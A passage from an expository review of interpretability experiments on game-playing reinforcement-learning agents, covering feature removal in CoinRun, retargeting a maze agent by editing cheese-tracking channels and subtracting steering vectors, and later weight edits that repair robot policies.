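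In the real network, the next convolutional layer takes a 5 by 5 patch of positions as input at a time. Its kernel (all its filters together) consists of 25 matrices, each 32 by 32, for a total of 25,600 weights. The edit multiplies each matrix by P. If v were exactly one channel, this would set the 800 weights applied to that channel to zero and leave the others unchanged. The real directions were each close to a single channel, so the edit had nearly this effect.

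### Which deaths increased

Hilton and colleagues ran each network on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the agent had hit. They also ran the original network in a version of the game where the buzzsaws were invisible but could still kill the character.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
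| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the number of levels that ended in a buzzsaw death from 37 to 1,276, and no other kind of death became more common. As a control, the direction for left-moving enemies was removed from the same layer in the same way, and buzzsaw deaths stayed at 0.36 percent. General damage to the network would not produce such different effects from the two edits.

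The results also show that the policy uses these directions. The researchers had found them through the value function, which does not affect the agent's moves after training. The policy could have relied on other channels to avoid buzzsaws, in which case the edit would have changed the value estimate but few of the moves.

The enemy edit was less precise. The number of levels in which right-moving enemies killed the agent rose from 12 to 97. That increase is far too large to attribute to chance, although Hilton and colleagues report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. They note that enemies can change direction. The agent may have misjudged an enemy while it was moving left and hit it after it turned round. The edited direction might also carry information about enemies moving right. Collision counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

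### How blind the agent was

Invisible buzzsaws show what complete blindness would look like. Even then, the agent died on a buzzsaw in only about a third of levels, because some of its usual jumps clear buzzsaws by luck. The edited agent's 12.76 percent is therefore a larger effect than it seems. As a share of the increase that invisibility caused, it is

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 0.39

By this measure, the edit made the agent about 39 percent blind to buzzsaws. The character can die only once per level, so the death rate understates how dangerous buzzsaws are to an agent that cannot see them at all. Correcting for this, on the assumption that the risk is constant throughout a level and the same in every level, lowers the figure to about 35 percent. Neither figure is necessarily the share of buzzsaws the agent missed, because it might have missed some entirely or responded to all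 of them too weakly or too late. The deaths also don't show whether the agent had stopped registering buzzsaws or had stopped avoiding them.

Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The network has no residual connections, so all information about the image passes through the third layer. The edit removed the chosen direction at every position in that layer, so the information the agent still used to detect buzzsaws must have passed through the layer's other directions.

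The agent may have a second route for detecting buzzsaws. When the researchers factorized the activations into 16 directions, they labelled one "buzzsaw obstacle" and another "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The second often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw on them, so removing it would probably also make the agent worse at landing on platforms. This would fit what Hilton and colleagues found when they briefly tried repeating the edit, which was that they could not get beyond about 50 percent blindness without harming the agent's other abilities. The maze agent also has spare routes for locating its cheese.

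### Objects that were not there

The network also made the opposite mistake of detecting objects that were absent, which Hilton and colleagues call hallucination. They found these cases by searching for steps where events turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. A hallucination shows up in this search because the value estimate jumps and immediately returns to its previous level, although nothing has happened in the game.

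In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. Attribution traced the rise to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that was next to a wall, as coins usually are. In another case, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent for one step. The character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw direction. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but most of the effect came from the character.

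The researchers think the network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels, which would explain why it can mistake a bit of scenery for a coin. Attributions are indeed concentrated in very few places. In one image, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80 percent of the total attribution.

The coin case is easier to interpret than the buzzsaw case. In the buzzsaw image, most directions had large positive and negative attributions at once, and much of the attribution lay outside all the labelled directions. Hilton and colleagues have no good explanation for this. A more direct test in both cases would be to repaint the suspect pixels and recompute the value. Neither hallucination lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

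The unedited agent sometimes died from real failures of perception. In one level, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it for a few steps while the character was in mid-air, much as in the invisible-buzzsaw test. With no memory of the buzzsaw, the agent steered too far to the right, and when the buzzsaw reappeared it was too late to avoid it.

### Varied levels and readable directions

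The edit was possible only because the network had a direction that mostly represented buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues could find such directions easily in the third layer but hardly at all in the others. CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects from level to level, and the third layer is where the network locates them. But the generator always draws the objects from the same few pictures, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised the pictures' colours.

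They propose the diversity hypothesis, that features people can interpret tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the game levels used in training vary enough at that level of abstraction. The reasoning for "only if" is that a network trained on a few game levels can do well by memorising incidental details, so it doesn't need general detectors. They don't expect the "if" half to hold strictly, because detecting something that varies but doesn't matter to the game wouldn't help the network.

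To test the idea, they trained two networks for each of seven different numbers of training levels. Two researchers then judged eight directions from each network without knowing how many levels it had been trained on. For each direction, they judged whether it consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. In the table, the middle column averages the two networks and the last column averages the four sets of judgements.

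| Training levels | New levels completed | Directions judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The value function of a network trained on only 100 levels rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. The network's directions focused on irrelevant background objects.

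The trend is clear, but it rests on unreliable judgements. One researcher rated 52.5 percent of the directions in a 100-level network as interpretable, while the other rated only 8.75 percent of them interpretable. The smoothness of the value function could also reveal roughly how many levels a network had trained on. The researchers stopped collecting judgements once they thought the trend was obvious, which can bias the result. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

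One of their own experiments also counted against the simple idea that variety at the level of pixels produces interpretable features. They retrained the network on a game with randomly generated pictures for the objects, and tried adding noise to the images. If the idea were right, the method of generating artificial images should have started to work, but neither change made a noticeable difference. They suggest that variety may matter only when the game requires it, and CoinRun requires very little visual skill.

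A later paper, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, applies the same five-layer design to Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects coloured keys, opens locks with them and finally reaches a gem. The experiment placed each of the three keys and the gem in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and recorded each channel's average activation as the agent approached. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, although the hypothesis might lead one to expect a separate direction for each object, since the paper describes training on an unlimited supply of generated levels. Over a run, the channels' activity for one object had an average correlation with their activity for another of 0.956 in the third of the four convolutional layers examined most closely, and 0.931 in the fourth.

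These could have been several detectors mixed together in the same channels. The researchers tested this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express activations as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. Five autoencoders for each of the two layers did not separate the objects, and single features still affected the agent's pursuit of several of them. However, individual channels in the first layer did specialise. Five identified the blue key, five the red key and three the gem, each with over 90 percent accuracy.

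Varied levels therefore don't guarantee one removable direction per object in the layers a researcher might want to edit. But in Heist, the keys always come in the same order (blue, green, red). Since the levels don't vary the order of targets, the shared channels may not count against the hypothesis.

Labels may also fail on levels unlike those used to assign them. When Langosco and colleagues repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins, several directions mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. But they recomputed the directions from the new levels, so the original coin direction might still have existed but not ranked among the most important.

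### From damage to repair

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished and undated draft, describes swapping one direction for another in a CoinRun agent that has a memory. Whenever the agent's memory moved in the direction associated with buzzsaws, the edit instead moved it in the direction associated with boxes, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. A swap gives a more specific prediction than a removal because it implies which mistake the agent should make. But the draft gives no figures, so it adds only weak support.

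All these edits make an agent worse. Hilton and colleagues left open whether editing could improve an agent, and several experiments from November 2026 show that it can. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the language model Claude received the weights of a small network that was failing at MountainCar, a game in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The network pushed the car right at every step. Each of Claude's edits made one unit detect which way the car was moving and made the network push in that direction, overriding the units it had learned in training. Such an edit can fix the behaviour without revealing much about how the original network worked.

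In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 repair π0.5, a large robot policy, in simulation. For each task, the agent looked for activity in the policy that marked a recurring failure, such as the gripper hovering above a bell. It then rewired two almost inactive units to add a corrective movement in that situation. The edits changed about 6,000 of the policy's 3.35 billion weights. On new scenes, the success rate rose from 56.5 to 70.5 percent for hitting a block with a hammer, from 87.3 to 96.7 percent for pressing the bell, and from 67.7 to 84.4 percent for putting objects in a basket. Edits for two other tasks brought no significant improvement.

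Their controls go further than those in the CoinRun experiment. Random edits of equal size did not consistently change success. The bell edit with its sign flipped, which raised the gripper instead of lowering it, increased hovering failures from 4 to 19 in 100 scenes. The direction of the edit therefore mattered, as well as its size and location.

Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, repaired a different fault in a version of the same policy. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the robot usually let go of the cube before reaching the bowl. It did much better when told explicitly that the cube should go in the bowl. They calculated a weight edit that made the network process the original wording much as it processed the explicit wording. Success rose from 27 to 106 of 128 attempts, while a random edit of the same size had no effect.

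They also found that rerunning the unedited policy from the same starting points changed about a third of the outcomes, so in a small test, chance can easily look like an effect. The increase from 37 to 1,276 buzzsaw deaths in CoinRun is far too large to be explained by such variation. Perception was harder to repair than to damage. When the robot reached for a similar-looking object instead of the right one, the edits that Abbas and Seraj tried did not help.

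## Moving the internal marker of a target

Hilton and colleagues removed a signal from the CoinRun network, and the agent ran into buzzsaws. Mini and colleagues instead tried moving a signal in the maze network. If some activations mark the cheese's location and later layers use that mark to choose moves, shifting the mark should send the mouse to a different square even though the maze is unchanged. General damage to the network could not easily explain this result. A mouse with a damaged network might wander or get stuck, but it would rarely follow the right corridors to a square the researchers had picked in advance.

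### Channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues picked out the 11 cheese-tracking channels by eye from the 128 in the middle of the network. They drew channels as coloured grids, moved the cheese around the maze, and looked for patches of high activation that moved with it.

Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, noticed channel 55 first, while browsing the channels affected by the cheese vector, a steering vector made from runs with and without cheese. The channel's activations are positive around the cheese, typically about 0.6, and slightly negative elsewhere, around −0.2. Grietzer set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly less inclined to go for the cheese, and he noticed no other change.

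The 11 channels were chosen by eye, which could miss channels that carry the cheese's position in a less obvious pattern than a moving patch. The chosen channels could also carry other information, and many of their activations cannot depend on the cheese at all, because each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance across the image. By this depth, cheese in the top-left corner can affect only a 5 by 5 block of positions in a channel, or 25 out of 256, and cheese in the middle can affect a 10 by 10 block. The other activations depend on whatever walls and corridors are near them. Resampling can test whether later layers use those activations.

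### Borrowing activations from another maze

The hypothesis was that the 11 channels affect the mouse's moves only by passing on the position of the cheese in the image. If so, replacing their activations with those from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should leave the moves unchanged. Using activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse move as though its own cheese were in that other position. This reasoning comes from causal scrubbing, a method that tests a claim about part of a network by swapping in activations that should be interchangeable if the claim is true.

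Mini and colleagues made these swaps in 200 mazes and checked whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40 percent of cases when the activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. Under the strict hypothesis, the action should never change when the cheese is in the same place, so the 11 percent counts against it. The researchers conclude that the channels also weakly influence the action through something other than the cheese's position.

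The 40 percent is harder to interpret, because even a perfect marker would not have scored 100 percent. Two cheese positions may be along the same branch of a maze, and the mouse often heads for the top-right corner wherever the cheese is. In individual mazes, activations from a maze with cheese near the top right drew the mouse there. Activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right usually sent it to the top right instead, much as the mouse tends to ignore real cheese far from that corner. A fairer benchmark would be the share of mazes in which moving the actual cheese changes the mouse's move.

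The resampling experiment on GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* avoided this difficulty. It used only pairs of runs that shared no optimal action and in which the model had picked an optimal action both times, so successfully transferring the position of the goal or the agent should have changed the action every time. The action changed in 0 of 456 runs, which is much clearer evidence of failure than the 60 percent of maze moves that stayed the same.

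### A weaker result across whole mazes

A change in the cheese's position should matter most at the decision square, but Mini and colleagues also measured the effect of resampling at every open square in 30 mazes. At each square they calculated the total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, and averaged it over the squares. For comparison, they did the same with 11 channels drawn at random from the rest of the layer.

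| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference was small. About 70 percent of the average change (0.88 out of 1.26) remained when the cheese was in the same place. If these channels carried only the cheese's position, the remaining change should have been close to zero, and certainly not larger than the change for random channels.

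Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly affect the moves in general. Results for single channels fit this. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the move probabilities by 0.18 percent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 percent with it elsewhere. For channel 52, which they chose at random, both figures were 0.06 percent. Channel 55 therefore affects the moves more than channel 52 in both cases, and only part of its effect depends on where the cheese is.

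The average can also hide the changes that matter. In a maze with 100 open squares, the average change is 1 percent if the mouse's choice at one fork reverses completely and nothing else changes. It is also 1 percent if one percentage point of probability moves at every square, but then the mouse will almost always take the same route as before. A reader of the first write-up by Mini and colleagues raised this problem and suggested giving more weight to the squares the mouse is likely to visit.

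Together, the two experiments show that the channels pass on more than the cheese's position. They also support the view that this position is an important part of what the channels pass on and can determine which way the mouse turns at a fork.

### Setting one activation to 5.5

Resampling can only move the marker to places where another maze has cheese, and it also brings in the rest of that maze's pattern. Mini and colleagues therefore tried writing the marker in by hand to retarget the agent, which means making it head competently for a different place or object.

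The researchers first choose a square in the maze and find the matching position in channel 55. The game grid is 25 by 25 and the channel is 16 by 16, so they scale one onto the other. For example, a square near column 19 of the maze matches a position near column 12 of the channel, since both are about three quarters of the way across. The match is approximate because each activation covers a patch about 1.6 squares wide. The network processes the image as usual up to the layer containing channel 55, where the researchers overwrite that one activation with 5.5. The remaining layers then compute the action probabilities, the mouse moves, and the researchers repeat the edit at the next step.

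After an edit to one of 32,768 activations, the mouse often walks to the chosen region and ignores the real cheese. The image still shows the cheese in its original place, and the other ten channels still track it there. Mini and colleagues note that if the network had used the cheese's position to work out where the top-right corner was, conflicting positions in different channels might have ruined the mouse's ability to navigate.

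The researchers chose the value of 5.5 by trying a range of values on a single maze. It is about nine times channel 55's normal value at the cheese, which makes it off-distribution, meaning unlike the activations that occurred in training. The later layers may therefore respond to it in ways that they never respond to real cheese. The mouse takes an orderly route to the target, so the edit is probably not merely disrupting the network. But the experiment shows what a very strong signal in this channel can do, which may be more than the channel does in ordinary play.

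To test which part of the channel's pattern matters, the researchers set every activation in channel 55 to −0.2 except the one at the target, which they set to 5.6. The steering worked about as well as before, and the mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, probably because the edit had erased this channel's mark there. The steering therefore seems to depend mostly on the high value. The negative values could in principle have mattered too, because although the next block of layers starts by replacing negative numbers with zero, a residual connection carries the originals around that step.

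### Scoring a path to any square

To measure how well the edit works, Mini and colleagues needed a score for every square in a maze. The probability that the mouse walks straight to a square is the product of the probabilities of each correct move, but this product shrinks with every extra step, so distant squares would score badly even with a fairly reliable mouse. They used the normalized path probability, which corrects for length:

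P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of steps on the shortest path from the start to the square, and each p is the probability the policy assigns to the correct move at that step. The result is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

Suppose the target is three steps away and the correct moves have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability of making all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, and the normalized path probability is the cube root of that, 0.6. A six-step path with a probability of 0.6 at every step also scores 0.6, although the mouse would walk it without a mistake less than 5 percent of the time.

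The score is therefore not the probability of arriving, and it can be high even when the mouse usually goes the wrong way. For example, on a ten-step path, the correct move might have a probability of 0.95 at each of nine corridor steps but only 0.05 at the one fork. The score would be about 0.71, although the mouse would turn correctly at the fork one time in 20 and walk the whole path directly about 3 percent of the time. This makes the score better for comparing edits than for judging how often any one of them succeeds.

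### How far the marker can pull the mouse

Mini and colleagues targeted each open square in turn in 100 mazes. They removed the real cheese from these mazes to make the results less variable, so the scores don't measure how well the edit competes with cheese. They compared the unedited network with several ways of attracting the mouse. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to 1.0 raised the average to 0.695.

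The improvement is modest, but each channel was changed much less. Spreading the edit over more channels evidently helps in its own right. The total change was also twice as large (11 activations of 1.0, against one of 5.5), but a third version makes this a less likely explanation for the higher score. It set one activation to 2.3 in each of the seven channels that the researchers considered most effective. Its total change was the largest, at 16.1, yet its scores fell between the other two.

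Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find. That is plausible, since they picked the 11 channels by eye and did not edit the other 117. But the edits were also crude, which could explain part of the gap. Real cheese produces a patch of activations with a particular shape in each channel, while the edit produces a single spike. Copying the patterns that real cheese produces in the 11 channels, for every target square, would show how much of the gap remains.

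The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the edits worked best for targets on or near its path to the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, the average score fell from about 0.9 for squares on this path to under 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. A mouse choosing at random among the five actions would score 0.2, so the edit gave little control over the most distant squares. The unedited mouse is also unlikely to visit those squares, so the researchers divided the score with the edit by the score without it. This ratio was above 1 on average at every distance, which means the edit generally made the mouse more likely to head for the target. Far from the usual route, though, the effect was often too small to get the mouse there, and in some mazes the most probable path did not change.

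Scores also fell as mazes got larger. Mini and colleagues had given the opposite impression in their first write-up, where they showed three randomly generated mazes and remarked that the larger maze seemed easier to steer in. The edit had little effect in one of the three. A handful of recordings of a mouse walking to a red dot is persuasive but a poor guide to what the edit does in general.

None of these figures is the probability of reaching a target. When a reader asked about steering the mouse to particular corners, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, guessed without measuring that editing about 11 activations would work 50 percent of the time for the top left and about 14 percent for the bottom right.

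### From the cheese's position to a direction

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up from July 2023, helps explain why the marker loses its influence away from the corner. It examines the same network's last convolutional layer, well after the cheese-tracking channels. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, which determines whether the mouse has to go up or right to reach the cheese. Several channels in this layer correspond to directions of movement. Channel 121 has high activations when the mouse should go up, and channel 73 does when it should go right.

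These direction channels reliably indicated the way to the cheese only in mazes like those used in training. The follow-up looked at decision squares where channel 73 was strongly active. When the cheese was in the top-right region, going right led to the cheese 98 percent of the time, and the mouse went right in all of those cases. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98 percent of the time, but the cheese lay in that direction in only 33 percent of cases. In the other cases, going right led towards the corner. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese in the first set of mazes.

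Setting channel 121 to zero showed that the channel affects the mouse's moves. In 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the unedited mouse found the cheese 40 percent of the time and the edited mouse 52 percent. But the mouse rarely needs to go up to reach that corner, so weakening any upward push would help. The same edit could hurt in mazes where the cheese lies up a side passage.

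Channel 55 tracks the cheese even in parts of the maze where the mouse tends to ignore it, but in those cases the direction channels often favour the top-right corner. Somewhere between the two layers, whatever draws the mouse to that corner outweighs the cheese's position. A stronger marker can sometimes reverse this, which would explain why the researchers needed a value as high as 5.5 and why even that failed for distant targets.

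### Redundant, distributed and retargetable

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". The strength of the evidence differs for each of these three properties.

Eleven channels track the same object, and setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese, which suggests that the channels are redundant. However, they don't all work the same way. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 steers the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Attribution with integrated gradients also suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. Mini and colleagues suspect that each channel triggers cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. If so, removing one channel might have little effect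 on cheese-seeking in most mazes but a large effect in a few.

"Distributed" has better support, because editing all the channels worked better than editing one, and the stronger effect of real cheese suggests that even more of the network is involved. "Retargetable" is accurate only in a limited sense, because the edit makes the mouse more likely to reach a chosen square but does not guarantee that it will.

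"Goal" is the most debatable word in the phrase. People disagreed from the start about whether channel 55 encodes a belief about where the cheese is or part of a motivation to seek it. The maze makes this hard to settle because cheese is the only kind of object in it worth reaching, so a mark that means "cheese is here" would have the same effect on the mouse as one that means "go here".

### Agents with several targets

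Experiments on an agent with several targets can show whether an internal marker represents a place or an object. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* tested this in the game Heist, using a cross-shaped maze with the three keys and the gem in different arms. The locks were removed so that the agent could go straight to any key or the gem. Without any editing, the agent collected the blue key first 93 percent of the time, consistent with the order it had learned in training.

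Raising one activation in one channel could draw the agent to another arm, much as in the cheese maze. But most of the successful edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The researchers regard these edits as a test of what the weights make possible, not an imitation of the network's normal behaviour. The same caution applies to the value of 5.5 used in channel 55.

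They got a clearer result with a value inside the normal range. In this network, strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero once the agent has collected the object there. Setting the activations to zero in three arms sent the agent to the fourth arm every time, although it was free to enter any of them. When the researchers shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. These activations therefore mark places worth visiting, regardless of which object is there.

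The researchers could also change the agent's target without moving a marker. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one of the later convolutional layers made the agent go for the green key in 94 percent of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key in 52 percent. They suggest that it goes for the green key because higher activations resemble those from a later stage of the game, when it has already collected the blue key. They are less sure why subtracting leads to the red key, and they could not predict which number would select which object.

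Some agents may have no marker to move. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* looked for one in an agent with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. The study trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict from the agent's activations which of several candidate goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but probes given only the raw observation were accurate too, so the study found no sign of a separate record of the goal in the activations. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue a different goal.

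Editing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one only for killing cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to score as well as the retrained copy. But each new target needed its own round of training, and the author suspects the transplants strengthened existing reflexes for particular tasks. In the cheese maze, the same edit to channel 55 can target any square without further training, because the network already has a grid of activations laid out like the maze.

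## Ignoring an object or failing to see it

Before they found the cheese-tracking channels, Mini and colleagues made the mouse walk past its cheese by subtracting a steering vector from the network's activations. They introduced this technique as a possible way to change an agent's goals without retraining it. Grietzer then suggested that the subtraction instead stops the network from registering the cheese.

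### Computing the cheese vector

This steering vector is the cheese vector, the difference between runs on the same maze with and without cheese. In both runs the mouse is on its starting square at the bottom left. If A stands for the 32,768 activations about halfway through the network, the vector is

v = A(start, cheese) − A(start, no cheese)

They then subtract v at every step, wherever the mouse has got to. Each maze has its own vector.

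Mini and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network with only two activations. If these are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector is (1, 1). Suppose the mouse later reaches the top-right corner, where the activations with cheese in view would normally be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), and the rest of the network computes the next move from those numbers.

On the starting square, the subtraction has to work, because it turns (1, 3) back into (0, 2). Elsewhere there is no such guarantee. If the mouse in the top-right corner of the maze without cheese would produce (−1, −2), the edited activations match the first number but not the second. On any square s, subtracting v is the same as removing the cheese only if

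A(s, cheese) − A(s, no cheese) = v

In other words, the cheese must contribute the same numbers to the activations whether the mouse is on square s or on the starting square.

The short reach of convolutional layers makes this condition easier to meet than it may seem. At this depth, each position receives information from up to about eight maze squares away in every direction. If the mouse is more than about 16 squares from the cheese, horizontally or vertically, no position receives information about both. When the mouse's starting square and current square are both that far from the cheese, subtracting v has exactly the same effect as removing the cheese. In smaller mazes, or when the mouse gets closer to the cheese, the match is only approximate.

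### The effect at the fork

Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting the vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of turning towards the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probability of doing anything else, such as standing still or going back, barely changed. The probability of turning towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

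To test whether any large enough disturbance would make the mouse miss its cheese, the researchers added random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries, and the mouse's moves became incoherent. The cheese vector had left the mouse heading competently for the corner, so its effect was more specific than random damage. But the cheese vector can be nonzero only around the cheese. If the random numbers covered the whole grid, they were a much larger disturbance overall, and random numbers only in that area would have been a fairer comparison.

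When the researchers added the cheese vector instead of subtracting it, the probability of turning towards the cheese did not change.

### Weaker cheese-seeking or hidden cheese

The researchers first hypothesized that the vector held a general motivation to seek cheese. Grietzer proposed instead that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one particular place in the image. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

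If the vector weakens a general motivation to seek cheese, subtracting it should work in every maze, but if it hides cheese at one place, it should work only in mazes that have cheese there. Mini and colleagues tested this with the vector from seed 0 (a seed is the number from which the game generates a maze). Subtracting it in seed 3 did nothing. In seed 795, which has different walls but its cheese in the same place, the mouse ignored the cheese. Vectors often worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, both horizontally and vertically. Two maze squares are little more than one position in the network's 16 by 16 grid, so the subtracted pattern would still largely overlap the pattern the cheese produces.

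The failure in seed 3 also serves as a control, because the researchers subtracted a real cheese vector with its usual structure and the mouse behaved as before.

These results count strongly against a general motivation, although they come from inspecting plots of individual mazes, not from a statistical test. They don't rule out a motivation tied to a place. If the network marked the cheese's square with a signal that meant "go here", subtracting that signal would also work only in mazes with cheese nearby.

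The two explanations also differ on what should happen when the researchers add the vector. If the vector represents motivation, adding it should increase cheese-seeking, but it did not. On Grietzer's account, adding the vector strengthens the signal that there is cheese where the network has already detected it, which need not change the agent's behaviour.

The result fits that account but supports it less strongly than it appears to. At the median decision square, the mouse already had a 0.81 probability of turning towards the cheese, which left limited room for an increase. The experiments with channel 55 also showed that the network can respond to a signal far stronger than real cheese produces. In a March 2023 follow-up, Turner reports that adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in seed 0 for another agent, which was trained with cheese in a 6 by 6 region instead of a 5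 by 5 one.

The most direct test compares the edited mouse in a maze with cheese to the unedited mouse in the same maze without cheese. If the edit hides the cheese, the two should behave identically on every square. If it only weakens the pursuit of cheese, they need not match exactly, because some attraction might remain or the edit might overshoot and make the mouse avoid the cheese.

Mini and colleagues found that the two mice behaved in essentially the same way throughout the maze in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. The researchers concluded that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does but "not the whole story". The short reach of the convolutional layers may explain some of the mismatch. Seed 7 is a simple U-shaped maze, in which the mouse is probably never far from the cheese, so a vector computed at the starting square may fit poorly elsewhere.

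Turner also repeated the subtraction on the 14 other agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, whose cheese regions ranged from a single square to 15 by 15. He had given an 80 percent probability that it would clearly work on at least seven of them. The 2 by 2 agent went out of its way for cheese too rarely to give a clear result, but the subtraction worked on every other agent that did so, so the effect is not specific to one network.

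The result was less clear for the 14 by 14 agent, because the edited mouse weakly avoided the cheese. If the edit had only hidden the cheese, the mouse would have had no reason to avoid that part of the maze. Turner suggests that a smaller multiple of the vector might have worked better. Subtracting too much could leave a negative signal at the cheese's position, which the network would never produce for either cheese or an empty square. Depending on its size, the subtraction could therefore weaken, cancel or reverse the cheese's signal.

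The vector also differs from the buzzsaw edit of Hilton and colleagues because it depends on position, whereas their edit removed a direction at every position in a layer. Mini and colleagues report that Turner first put the probability that steering vectors would work at least as well as that edit at 70 percent. He lowered it to 40 percent when he realised that buzzsaws move within the image, then raised it to 60 percent after later results. The cheese stays in one place for a whole episode, so a fixed subtraction can keep hiding it, but in CoinRun the same subtraction would soon be in the wrong place.

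### Subtracting the cheese from the pixels

A reader of the first write-up by Mini and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which the cheese vector is subtracted from the input image itself. The vector is then the difference between a picture with the cheese and the same picture without it, which is zero everywhere except on the cheese's square. Subtracting it replaces the cheese perfectly with empty floor wherever the mouse is standing, so this edit unambiguously removes the cheese from the network's input.

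The reader expected the subtraction to keep working in later layers as long as the network was mostly decoding the image. If the subtraction stopped working at some layer, that would show the agent had started planning its moves by then.

At the other end of the network, subtracting the vector from the final action scores pushes the mouse away from one direction without hiding the cheese or weakening the goal of reaching it. Suppose the cheese raises the score for "up" by 2 when the mouse is on the starting square. The vector then contains a 2 for "up", and subtracting it discourages the mouse from going up on every square, including those where the cheese lies to the right and going up would not lead to it.

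"Erasing the cheese" is an accurate description only as long as the cheese contributes the same numbers wherever the mouse is. This must stop being true somewhere between the pixels and the scores, because the right move towards the cheese depends on where the mouse is. But the change need not be a sign of planning. When the mouse and the cheese are close together, they can affect the same activations simply because the same filters cover both.

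Turner chose the layer for the cheese vector by trying the subtraction at every available layer and picking the one that seemed interesting. He later recalled that the subtraction didn't really work anywhere else, though he had not checked recently. If he remembered correctly, the failure at earlier layers is puzzling. Information has travelled less far in those layers, so the subtraction should be closer to perfect erasure there than halfway through the network. It may have failed because some of the layers carried only part of the signal, while residual connections took the rest past them.

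A systematic version of the test would subtract the vector at each layer in turn and measure how far the mouse's move probabilities differ from those in a maze without cheese. This would show at which layers the subtraction can't be described as erasing the cheese. It would also be more informative than checking whether the mouse still avoids the cheese, which it might do for other reasons.

### A vector for the top-right corner

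The top-right corner contains no object to hide, so a vector for the corner might seem more likely to represent a goal. After Turner had failed to find other vectors that changed the mouse's behaviour, Grietzer noticed that the mouse heads for the top right more strongly when the furthest square it can reach in that direction is closer to the corner of the maze.

Turner therefore edited a maze to open a corridor to the corner. He left the cheese alone, kept the mouse on its starting square and computed the top-right vector:

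u = A(start, corridor open) − A(start, original maze)

An isolated empty square in the corner was not enough, because the mouse had to be able to reach it. (The formula in the paper by Mini and colleagues puts the two mazes in the opposite order, but their illustration of the method matches Turner's account.)

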